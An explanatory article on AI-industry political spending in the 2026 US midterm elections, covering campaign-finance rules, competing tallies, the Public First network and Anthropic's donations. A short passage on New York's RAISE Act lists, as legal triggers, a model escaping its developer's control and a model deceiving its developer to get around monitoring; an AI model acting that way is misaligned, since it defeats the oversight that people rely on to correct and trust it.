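# AI safety money in the 2026 US midterm elections

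## How money enters US elections and what the AI dispute was about

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and many governors and state legislators. Two camps with money from the AI industry tried to shape the result. The light-regulation groups want few rules for AI and want them set nationally. The largest of these groups, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The safety groups want stronger regulation. The AI company Anthropic is a major funder of their largest network, Public First. By mid-October, groups and donors on the safety side had spent $48 million, according to a count by the news outlet Axios.

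A total like that can include several kinds of money. US law gives donors three main ways to put money into a federal election, which differ in how much a donor may give and in how much the public finds out and when.

### Three routes for a political gift

The most restricted route is a direct contribution to a candidate's own campaign. *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports, lists a limit of $3,500 from one person to one candidate per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so a donor can usually give the same candidate $7,000 over a cycle. Companies and unions cannot give to federal candidates from their own treasuries. The campaign must list every donor who gives more than $200. In the last weeks before the vote, it must also report any gift of $1,000 or more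 within 48 hours, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Super PACs date from 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that January that companies and unions may spend without limit on elections, and *SpeechNow v. FEC* later allowed committees to pool such money. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees may give to super PACs, but foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

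A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money, but it may not give to campaigns or coordinate its spending with them. It instead makes independent expenditures, which are ads, mailers and other messages that urge a vote for or against a named candidate and are not arranged with any campaign. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* explains what counts as coordination. If the candidate asked for the ad, helped choose its audience or timing, or discussed campaign plans substantively with the buyer, the ad counts as a contribution and falls under the cap. Hiring a consultant or staffer who worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days can also make the ad a contribution, if that person passes on the campaign's plans. But most of these tests exempt information from public sources, including the candidate's own website, so campaigns have considerable room to make their needs known publicly.

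The third route is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code and meant to promote "social welfare." People and companies may give it any amount. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets it lobby without limit and do some campaign work, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that "primary" has no clear threshold and depends on the facts of each case (money, staff time, purpose), and that Congress has barred the IRS from spending funds on a new rule. Since 2020, these nonprofits have had to report the size of each large gift to the IRS but not the giver's name. Critics of big money in politics call election spending from such hidden sources "dark money," a term used in the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

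### Following $1 million

A hypothetical engineer who wants Congress to regulate AI gives $1 million to a super PAC on October 20, 2026, two weeks before the vote. On October 25, the super PAC spends it on television ads against an incumbent. Within 24 hours, the super PAC has to tell the FEC how much it spent and which candidate it opposed. The ads also have to name the super PAC as the payer.

Her own name would become public later. Super PACs list donors only in their regular reports, and the report covering October 20 was due on December 3, a month after the election. It would include her name, address, occupation and employer. If she had instead given $1,000 to a candidate's campaign on the same day, voters could have seen her name within 48 hours.

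If she instead gives the million to a 501(c)(4), no FEC report records the gift when she makes it. The nonprofit's 2026 tax return, filed in 2027, will list a $1 million contribution without the donor's name. What else becomes public depends on how the nonprofit uses the money.

It might lobby, or run ads that praise or attack a politician without urging people to vote for or against them. Most of this spending does not appear in FEC filings. The exception is broadcast, cable and satellite advertising that names a candidate shortly before an election. Between September 4 and November 3, 2026, a group that spent more than $10,000 on such ads had to file a notice within 24 hours.

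A nonprofit can also buy openly electoral ads in its own name, and the rules on disclosing who funded them have changed. In 2012 a nonprofit called Crossroads GPS reported more than $6 million of independent expenditures in Ohio's Senate race but no donors for them. A watchdog group complained and then sued, and in 2018 a federal judge threw out the FEC regulation that had allowed this. The FEC (2018) then issued guidance telling nonprofits that buy such ads to name anyone who had given them more than $200 to influence federal elections. Practitioners disagreed about which donors this covered, since many give without saying how their money should be used.

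The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) described an easy way around the problem, in which the nonprofit gives to a super PAC and the super PAC buys the ads. The super PAC's report then shows $1 million from the nonprofit but doesn't name the engineer, so her gift stays hidden unless she announces it. The example is realistic because both large AI networks pair the two kinds of group. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* links Leading the Future to a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI, and the nonprofit Public First Action to three PACs.

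Pairing a nonprofit with a super PAC also makes it easy to count the same money more than once. The engineer's $1 million can be reported as raised by the nonprofit, raised by the super PAC, and spent by the super PAC, and adding those figures together turns it into $3 million. Pledges are even less reliable, because they are only promises and don't appear in any filing until the money arrives. The most reliable figure for what a super PAC has left is its cash on hand, which is its bank balance on a report's closing date, though in October even that goes out of date within days.

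### The autumn 2026 calendar

A super PAC may report quarterly or monthly. The dates below come mostly from the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* and *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*.

| Report | Period | Due |
|---|---|---|
| October quarterly | July 1 – September 30 | October 15 |
| October monthly | September 1 – 30 | October 20 |
| Pre-general | October 1 – 14 | October 22 |
| Post-general | October 15 – November 23 | December 3 |
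| Year-end | November 24 – December 31 | January 31, 2027 |

Quarterly filers could skip the pre-general report if they had put no money into the election during those two weeks. Every PAC had to file the post-general report.

Reports of large independent expenditures come out much faster. The deadline was 48 hours up to October 14 and 24 hours from October 15 to November 1, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*. The thresholds are $10,000 for the 48-hour report and $1,000 for the 24-hour report, according to *When Are the FEC Filing Deadlines?* by the compliance company ISPolitical. So from October 22 until the vote, the public could see super PACs' large expenditures almost in real time, but no new reports on their donors came out.

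In many districts the decisive contest is a primary held months before any of these dates. A safe seat is one that the same party can expect to win every time, so the winner of that party's primary is all but certain to go to Congress. New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, is an example. NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) noted that its Democratic primary in June would probably decide who replaced the retiring Jerry Nadler. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Primaries draw fewer voters than general elections, and those voters have less to go on because the candidates share a party label. Outside groups therefore spend on the theory that a few million dollars of advertising will go further in a primary.

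### State laws and the push to override them

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that states have led on AI regulation for the past three years while President Trump has pressed for a single federal framework. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most advanced AI models. The three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law takes effect in 2027. Colorado has a law on discrimination by automated systems, and Utah and Texas have narrower AI laws.

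New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became the best-known of these in the campaign. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on December 19, 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, which the law firm Davis Polk describes in full, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or other serious crime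 without meaningful human involvement, or escape its developer's or user's control.

The company must report a serious incident to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test for deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, a week after the election (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

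The threat to such laws is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul's first signature, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Such an order can send government lawyers to court against a state, but the president needs Congress to override state AI laws wholesale. As of August 2026, NPR found that federal AI legislation had stalled in Congress.

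### The case for one national rule

A company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can in practice set the rule for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. States can also each adopt different definitions and deadlines. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, told Jenkins that a national framework could both protect people and foster innovation, and that this is very difficult to do state by state. An early ad from the network against Bores in New York warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation."

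The argument is also about China. Leading the Future's stated mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." The reasoning is that if the American lead over China is short, anything that slows American labs does strategic harm that no state legislature is in a position to weigh.

So far, state laws on frontier models form little of a patchwork. New York rewrote its bill to follow California's, and the two now share the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and criteria for a reportable incident. New York sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and adds a registration requirement and fees. The patchwork complaint is stronger once Colorado's law and others like it are counted, and other states don't have to follow what New York and California agreed on in 2026. The China argument applies less well to New York's RAISE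 Act, which requires companies to register, publish, report and keep to their own plans. Those duties would do little to slow a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. The argument works better against stricter laws that states might pass later.

### The case for leaving state law in place

The safety groups worry about the harms that the RAISE Act lists, and believe that companies racing each other will not voluntarily do enough to guard against them. On this view, reporting matters because a government cannot respond to a danger it has not heard about. The findings that the New York State Senate published with the bill call timely incident reports "essential" for that reason. Safety groups also campaign on jobs, children and the environment, which are broader concerns than those the frontier laws cover.

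Their second point is about what would replace state law. Public First Action does not reject a national standard, but it opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards," and few such safeguards exist at present. When Davis Polk reviewed the final RAISE Act, there was no federal standard for reporting AI incidents. Under the act, New York may let companies comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict in substance. Overriding the states before Congress has written such a rule would leave developers with no duty to report incidents.

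The state laws can fairly be called modest next to the dangers their supporters describe. Companies report incidents only after they happen, and the value of a published plan depends on the company that wrote it. These limits are a better argument for going beyond the RAISE Act than for removing it.

Both camps say they would accept a national framework, so they disagree mainly about how strict it should be and whether state laws should stay in force until it exists. Congress will have to settle both points. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties. This is probably one reason both networks have spent money supporting both Democrats and Republicans.

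## What Axios counted and how it compares with other tallies

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, published by Axios on October 14, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races so far in the cycle, according to a new analysis shared exclusively with Axios. Curi says the total includes donations by AI researchers. It also includes Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by tech workers that had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4).

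Nobody outside Axios can easily check the number, because Curi does not say who made the analysis. Either camp could have had a reason to promote a large figure, since safety groups want politicians to take them seriously and their opponents like to portray them as big money. The article does not list the races counted, so it is unclear whether the total includes state contests. It also gives no cutoff date for the donations. Most campaigns' third-quarter reports were not due until the day after the article came out, so the analysis probably either missed many of the summer's direct gifts to candidates or relied on the donors' own records.

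The meaning of "spent" is a bigger problem. A super PAC spends money when it buys an ad. A researcher who gives $7,000 to a campaign has also spent it in the ordinary sense, but the campaign then decides how to use it. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million, some of which may still have been in the bank in mid-October. If the analysis counted the whole sum, about a quarter of the $48 million reflects fundraising rather than spending.

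### How one dollar can count twice

Suppose an Anthropic employee gives $100,000 to Dream NYC, a safety-side PAC with money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, and Dream NYC spends it on ads. Adding individual donations to group spending would count that money twice, giving a total of $200,000 for $100,000 worth of advertising. A gift to a candidate's campaign would be counted only once, because no outside group reports spending it. The $48 million figure therefore avoids double counting only if individuals' gifts to super PACs were left out or subtracted. Axios published nothing that shows whether this was done.

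Transfers within a network can also be counted twice. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Leading the Future moved $10 million each to Think Big, its arm for Democratic candidates, and American Mission, its arm for Republican candidates. Adding up the receipts of all three committees without removing those transfers would count $20 million twice.

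Molly White, an independent researcher, follows crypto and AI money in the newsletter *Citation Needed* and runs a public tracker of it, *Tech Influence Watch*. In mid-October, the tracker's front page showed $526.6 million in contributions from the two industries, $352.2 million held by their committees and $182.6 million spent on federal elections. White cautions there that the three figures "aren't additive," because they count the same money as it moves from donors to PACs to elections. Adding them would give a total of more than $1 billion that counts some of the money more than once.

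White also appears to have excluded transfers between Leading the Future's three PACs. Citation Needed's *Networks* reports that the three had together raised $75.8 million by early July, and its *Beneficiaries* reports that AI industry donors had given the lead committee $75.1 million. If the combined figure included the transfers, it would be much further above what the donors gave.

Publicly available figures account for about $36 million of the $48 million. Public First's PACs had spent $20.8 million by early July, according to Citation Needed. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent $3.3 million for Alex Bores in New York. The rest of the $36 million is everything that Guardrails Alliance had raised. Gifts to campaigns could account for some of the other $12 million, but reaching that total would take more than 1,700 gifts of the maximum $7,000.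 The groups' later spending probably explains a good part of the remainder. Larger gifts from individuals to super PACs might too, but those are the gifts that risk being counted twice.

### The public trackers

Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, runs a tracker that takes all its data from the FEC. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the software collects filings every six hours for a curated list of PACs with known ties to the AI industry. Amended reports replace earlier versions. The tracker also follows transfers between PACs and donations by AI companies' employees, but its headline total includes only independent expenditures. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) recorded the totals as of November 6.

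White also uses FEC data and chooses which committees and donors to include. Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges that this choice takes judgment. The tracker covers only federal races. White would like to add state races, where the AI industry "has been spending heavily," but each state has its own disclosure system, and reconciling all 50 is too much work for one person. The election-day total for AI comes from White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026).

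Some older tallies still circulate. NPR used one from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) covered only the two biggest groups. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covered 17 committees and used records from the FEC, the IRS and other public sources.

| Tally | As of | What it covers | Spent |
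|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | June 12 | 17 PACs, from several kinds of public record | over $54 million |
| OpenSecrets, in NPR | late June | AI-focused super PACs, congressional races | $43.3 million |
| CNBC | end of June | the two biggest groups, 40 House and Senate candidates | at least $44 million |
| Curi | October 14 | safety groups and individual donors only | $48 million |
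| White | November 3 | AI PACs of both camps, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Transformer, in Gage | November 6 | AI-focused super PACs of both camps | $72.3 million |

Every total in the table except Axios' combines the two camps, so the difference between OpenSecrets' $43.3 million in June and Axios' $48 million in October does not measure growth over the summer.

Counts with the same scope agree well. In late June, OpenSecrets put spending by Leading the Future's network at $23.5 million and by Public First's PACs at $16.6 million, a total of $40.1 million. White counted $45.5 million for the same two networks by early July. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) made a separate count using FEC records and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, which ran into September. The increase over time is plausible. Tech Oversight Project had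 a higher total than OpenSecrets two weeks earlier, most likely because its list is longer and it uses sources beyond the FEC.

The gap between White's $79 million and Transformer's $72.3 million is harder to explain. White's total is three days older, so timing should make it the lower of the two. Transformer counted $44.4 million from safety groups and $27.9 million from the light-regulation side. But on October 12 White already counted $18.1 million from Think Big and $13.8 million from American Mission. Their combined $31.9 million is more than Transformer showed for the whole light-regulation side after the election, so at least $4 million of the $6.7 million gap seems to come from differing figures for Leading the Future. Gage notes a similar discrepancy in South Carolina, where the network's support for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate, came to $3.2 million in Transformer's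 tracker and $4.8 million in press reports.

White's numbers also put a rough ceiling on the safety groups' spending. If AI PACs spent $79 million in all and Leading the Future's two arms spent at least $31.9 million of it, the safety groups spent no more than about $47 million. Axios's figure was already $48 million three weeks before the election, which also exceeds Transformer's $44.4 million. Unless both trackers are missing a sizable safety group, the Axios figure has to include something besides super PACs' spending on federal races. Direct gifts to campaigns are the obvious candidate. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes an unusual volume of such gifts, especially from Anthropic employees, and notes that coverage of super PACs mostly overlooks them. Unspent money, state races and double counting could also have contributed.

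White also divides the $79 million by party, into $50.2 million that helped Democrats and $28.8 million that helped Republicans. This differs from Transformer's split between the camps, though the numbers look similar, because both networks have an arm for each party. White assigns each ad to the party it benefits, so an attack on one Democrat in a primary counts as help for the other Democrats in the race. White shows only $838,000 of AI money spent against Republicans' opponents, so the more than $8 million that Leading the Future spent on ads against Bores, the sponsor of an AI safety law, must be in the Democratic column.

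The date matters even more for comparisons between the camps. In an early version of Transformer's tracker, whose latest entries are from April 10, the light-regulation side had spent $8.15 million and the safety side $3.56 million. By early July the two big networks were much closer, at $24.7 million and $20.8 million. By November the safety side was well ahead.

None of these tallies reflects the post-general reports due on December 3. Those reports should change the spending totals only modestly, because the PACs' large ad purchases were already public, but receipts and bank balances can change a great deal. For example, *FEC Form 3X* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, shows $164.3 million in the bank on October 15 and $3.5 million on November 23.

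### Pledged, raised and spent

Many articles compare the safety side's money with the $100 million that Leading the Future had "amassed." *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that the network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. FEC filings show a smaller amount arriving more slowly. The super PAC raised just over $50 million by the end of 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2026) and another $25 million in the first three months of 2026. By early July, the three PACs had received only $75.8 million.

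The network itself announced much larger totals than this. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In the last week of June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put Leading the Future's fundraising at over $100 million, while NPR, relying on OpenSecrets, put it at more than $75 million. Both can be right, because an announced total can include promised money as well as money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. The nonprofit's money does not appear among the PACs' receipts unless it is passed on to them. How much of the difference comes from each source is not public.

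The gap between announcements and filings is even wider on the safety side. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic promised it another $20 million (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so no FEC report confirms the $80 million. The three PACs tied to it had reported only $9.2 million in receipts by early July.

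They had also spent $20.8 million by then, more than twice the $9.2 million they had apparently raised. Reporting deadlines mostly explain the gap. PACs report large ad purchases well before the receipts that paid for them, so, as Citation Needed explains, a committee can seem to spend money it never had. The $9.2 million was clearly incomplete, since another page of the same tracker credited one of the three PACs with $15.4 million in contributions from AI industry sources alone.

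| | Leading the Future and allies | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged or announced | about $100 million at launch; over $140 million with affiliates by April 2026 | $80 million by June 30, 2026 (Public First Action); $20 million more promised in July |
| Raised, from FEC data in early July | $75.8 million (three PACs) | $9.2 million (Public First's three PACs; incomplete) |
| Spent by early July | $24.7 million (same PACs) | $20.8 million (same PACs) |
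| Spent by November 6 | $27.9 million (whole camp) | $44.4 million (whole camp) |

Comparing $48 million with $100 million sets the safety side's spending on federal candidates (bottom row, right) against the money available to its opponents (top row, left), which makes the safety side look outmatched two to one. In spending alone, the safety side spent about 1.6 times as much as its opponents, or at most about 1.5 times as much if White's higher figure for Leading the Future is more accurate. In available money, Public First Action's $80 million and Anthropic's July promise total roughly $100 million, against Leading the Future's $140 million. So the light-regulation side probably had more money available, and the safety side spent more of what it had on federal candidates.

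Even the comparison along the top row is loose, because not all of a nonprofit's money goes to elections. According to Sledge, Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that its money not go to elections, so part of the $80 million was never available for ads about candidates. The bottom row leaves out state races. Leading the Future funded a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Meta funded super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California. Including state races would probably narrow the safety side's lead and could conceivably erase it.

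### Totals that measure something else

Some larger totals count donors' gifts instead of the groups' spending. The Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups by late September. That figure combines both camps, since it includes gifts from Anthropic as well as from OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Citation Needed's July total was higher, at $207 million, because it included AI industry donors' gifts to all 851 federal candidates and committees they supported. Of that, $42 million went to Donald Trump. Much of this giving may have had little to do with AI policy.

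After the election, headlines used a figure of $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) applied it to crypto and AI super PACs combined, and about $170 million of it was crypto money.

Totals for AI-generated political ads differ again because they depend on how an ad was made, not who paid for it. They would include an ad about grocery prices with a computer-generated shopper, but not an ad about AI regulation filmed with a camera.

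## The Public First network and Anthropic's money

About $26.4 million of the safety side's spending on federal candidates came from one network, Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, founded it in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future, which had launched three months earlier. Eth's supportive post *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, written in the days after the news broke, put the network's planned budget for the 2026 elections at $50 million to $100 million.

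The *New York Times* connected several wealthy people in tech to the launch, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*. But a representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organizations were funding the effort. None of the three men appears among the top donors to the network's super PACs.

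### One nonprofit and three super PACs

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), raises most of the money. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. A separate bipartisan super PAC, called Public First, collects large gifts from named individuals and passes them on. It has bought no election ads itself. The figures below come from the *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First* pages of Transformer's tracker.

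| Super PAC | Raised by September 30 | From the nonprofit | From the bipartisan PAC | Spent on candidates by December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $4.1 million | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $0.3 million | $7.9 million |
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | n/a | $0 |

Excluding transfers between PACs, the three took in about $29.7 million, including $24.3 million from the nonprofit Public First Action. Their filings therefore list Public First Action as the donor of roughly four-fifths of this money, but don't show who funded the nonprofit.

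The nonprofit seems to hold its money until a PAC needs it. In April, Carson told Axios that Public First Action had more than $50 million in the bank. The three PACs together had less than $3 million at the time. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that the nonprofit sent the PACs $5.5 million between February 17 and 24, shortly before the early March primaries in Texas and North Carolina.

This makes the PACs' bank balances a poor guide to what the network could spend. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) contrasted the PACs' $1.8 million in cash with the $31 million that Leading the Future held on June 30. But Leading the Future kept its reserve in a super PAC, whose balance is public, while Public First kept its reserve in a nonprofit that does not report its balance to the FEC.

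Public First Action can also advertise in its own name. The FEC entry *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists the group as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) argued that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to AI safeguards and that few organized efforts supported safeguards. The company wanted transparency rules for the most advanced models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks that use AI. It also favored a strong federal framework and opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

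The announcement included no limit on election spending, and news outlets reported the gift as campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described it as $20 million to back candidates who support regulation. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) also presented it as money for candidates.

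That impression was wrong, at least by Anthropic's account. In the spring, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the gift to "influence federal elections." Anthropic gave another $20 million on July 21 and described the condition more broadly. Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the nonprofit could not use either to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

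The two descriptions differ on state races, which matters because two of the politicians Public First Action promoted were running for governor. One was Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. On the day of Anthropic's first announcement, the nonprofit launched an ad supporting two of her bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). An ad about a bill counts as policy work, unlike one that says "vote for Blackburn," but it still puts a candidate's name and a flattering message in front of voters. Outsiders cannot see which donor's money paid for the ad.

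Anthropic's money can help a nonprofit's campaign work even if the nonprofit fully follows a condition on how the money is used. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and wants to spend $15 million on public education and $15 million on elections, leaving it $10 million short. If Anthropic gives $20 million for education only, that gift can cover the whole education budget, and all of the other donors' money can go to elections. The gift also helps the nonprofit comply with the tax rule that campaigning may not be its primary activity, since more spending on education leaves more room for gifts to super PACs.

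How much this mattered depends on what Public First Action would have done with less money. On June 30 it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, which leaves at least $60 million from other donors. The nonprofit had passed $24.3 million to the PACs by the end of September. If the announced total is right and the other donors set no similar conditions, it could have paid for every transfer more than twice over without using Anthropic's gifts. The condition therefore probably did little to limit the network's election spending, but the PACs also did not depend on Anthropic's corporate money.

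The company's stated aims became more ambitious between the two gifts. In February it asked mainly for transparency. In July it wrote that transparency alone was "insufficient" and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Critics suspect that the policies it favors would also help its business.

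### Amodei and the other named donors

Gifts from Anthropic's leaders and staff to the super PACs carry no such condition. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC on May 4. Four more employees gave a total of about $2.15 million between June 8 and 11: Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. On June 12 the PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was then near the end of its campaign for Alex Bores in New York.

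Some large donors work elsewhere. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated the gift. Cohen wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can."

Anthropic's people account for about $3.4 million of the $29.7 million that the three PACs took in, or 11 percent. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. The company is the largest known donor to the nonprofit, having given $40 million of what must be at least $100 million once its July gift is added to the June total. But most of the money behind the election ads came from donors the public cannot identify. In the spring, Transformer calculated that such donors had given the PACs at least $5.5 million, reasoning that Anthropic's gift could not be used to fund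 them. The same reasoning gives $24.3 million by the end of September. Carson has offered only a hint about who these donors are, telling CNBC that the group had received money from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

### How the network chose its candidates

Public First Action sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. It asked about transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security risks, legal protection for whistleblowers, and how the federal government and the states should divide responsibility for governing AI. Axios reported that the group also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic, so the questionnaire served a purpose even with candidates who received no money.

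In February the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races, according to *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (Wilkins, 2026). In July Carson told CNBC that it would spend in 50 to 60 races. Federal filings through December 1 list only 16 candidates whom its PACs supported or opposed. State races and the nonprofit's issue ads could add to that number, but the network's federal election spending was far more concentrated than Carson had forecast, with $15 million going to Bores alone.

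After the March primaries, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* contrasted the two big networks. Leading the Future had backed Texas candidates who were never in much danger and won outright, which let it claim early victories. Public First had backed candidates in close races, where its money was more likely to change the result but it was also more likely to lose.

That fits the argument Eth made for the network at its launch. Money has more effect in a primary than in a general election, and ads that introduce a candidate do more than later ads aimed at voters who already know the name. A smaller network that picks its races well should get more for each dollar than a larger one that has run out of cheap opportunities. Public First's PACs did spend early, paying out more than three-quarters of their eventual total by early July.

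The policy case for some of its choices was weak. Transformer found little public record on AI for two of the first three Texans the network supported, the Democrat Colin Allred and the Republican Alexandra Mealer. A Public First representative replied that both had expressed "strong views" on AI in private. That may be true, but voters could not check it, and a new member of Congress could easily forget a private assurance.

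### What the ads said

Eth explains why the ads an AI group pays for usually have little to do with AI. The ads are meant to show politicians that supporting the group's position will help them in elections and opposing it will hurt them. An ad only needs to win votes to do this, and one about health care or inflation may win more than one about model transparency. Crypto's super PACs used the same approach in 2024.

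In March, The Texas Tribune found that most ads from both camps' AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI. The Tribune's examples came from Leading the Future's side, so the finding is weaker evidence about Public First. The PACs' neutral names also made it hard for viewers to guess what the sponsors wanted. Eight months later, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found a more extreme case, in which one of Leading the Future's arms praised a Utah Democrat for having fought "MAGA," President Trump's movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior."

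Public First Action discussed AI policy more openly in its own ads. Besides the Blackburn ad, its largest known effort was a $15 million project for conservatives, announced in mid-July. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, the project opened with more than $7 million in advertising featuring four Republicans who had backed AI guardrails: Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds.

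If the nonprofit spent the full $15 million, the project cost nearly twice as much as all of Defending Our Values' election spending, and little or none of that money would appear in the usual totals of AI money. An ad thanking Hawley for supporting guardrails gives him a reason to keep supporting them and shows other Republicans that the position is safe. Donalds is an odder choice, because Leading the Future was putting $5 million behind his run for governor of Florida. Both networks were courting him, presumably with different hopes about what he would do.

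### The record in the primaries

By CNBC's count, the network had supported candidates in 11 races by early July, and all except Bores had won their primaries. The table shows the largest sums outside New York for candidates the network backed in primaries. The sums run through December 1, so some may include money for the general election.

| Candidate | Race | Spending in support |
|---|---|---|
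| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina, 4th district | $1.62 million |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas, 35th district | $1.49 million |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah, 3rd district | $999,000 |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 |
| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Texas, 9th district | $905,000 |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida, 25th district | $857,000 |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,000 |

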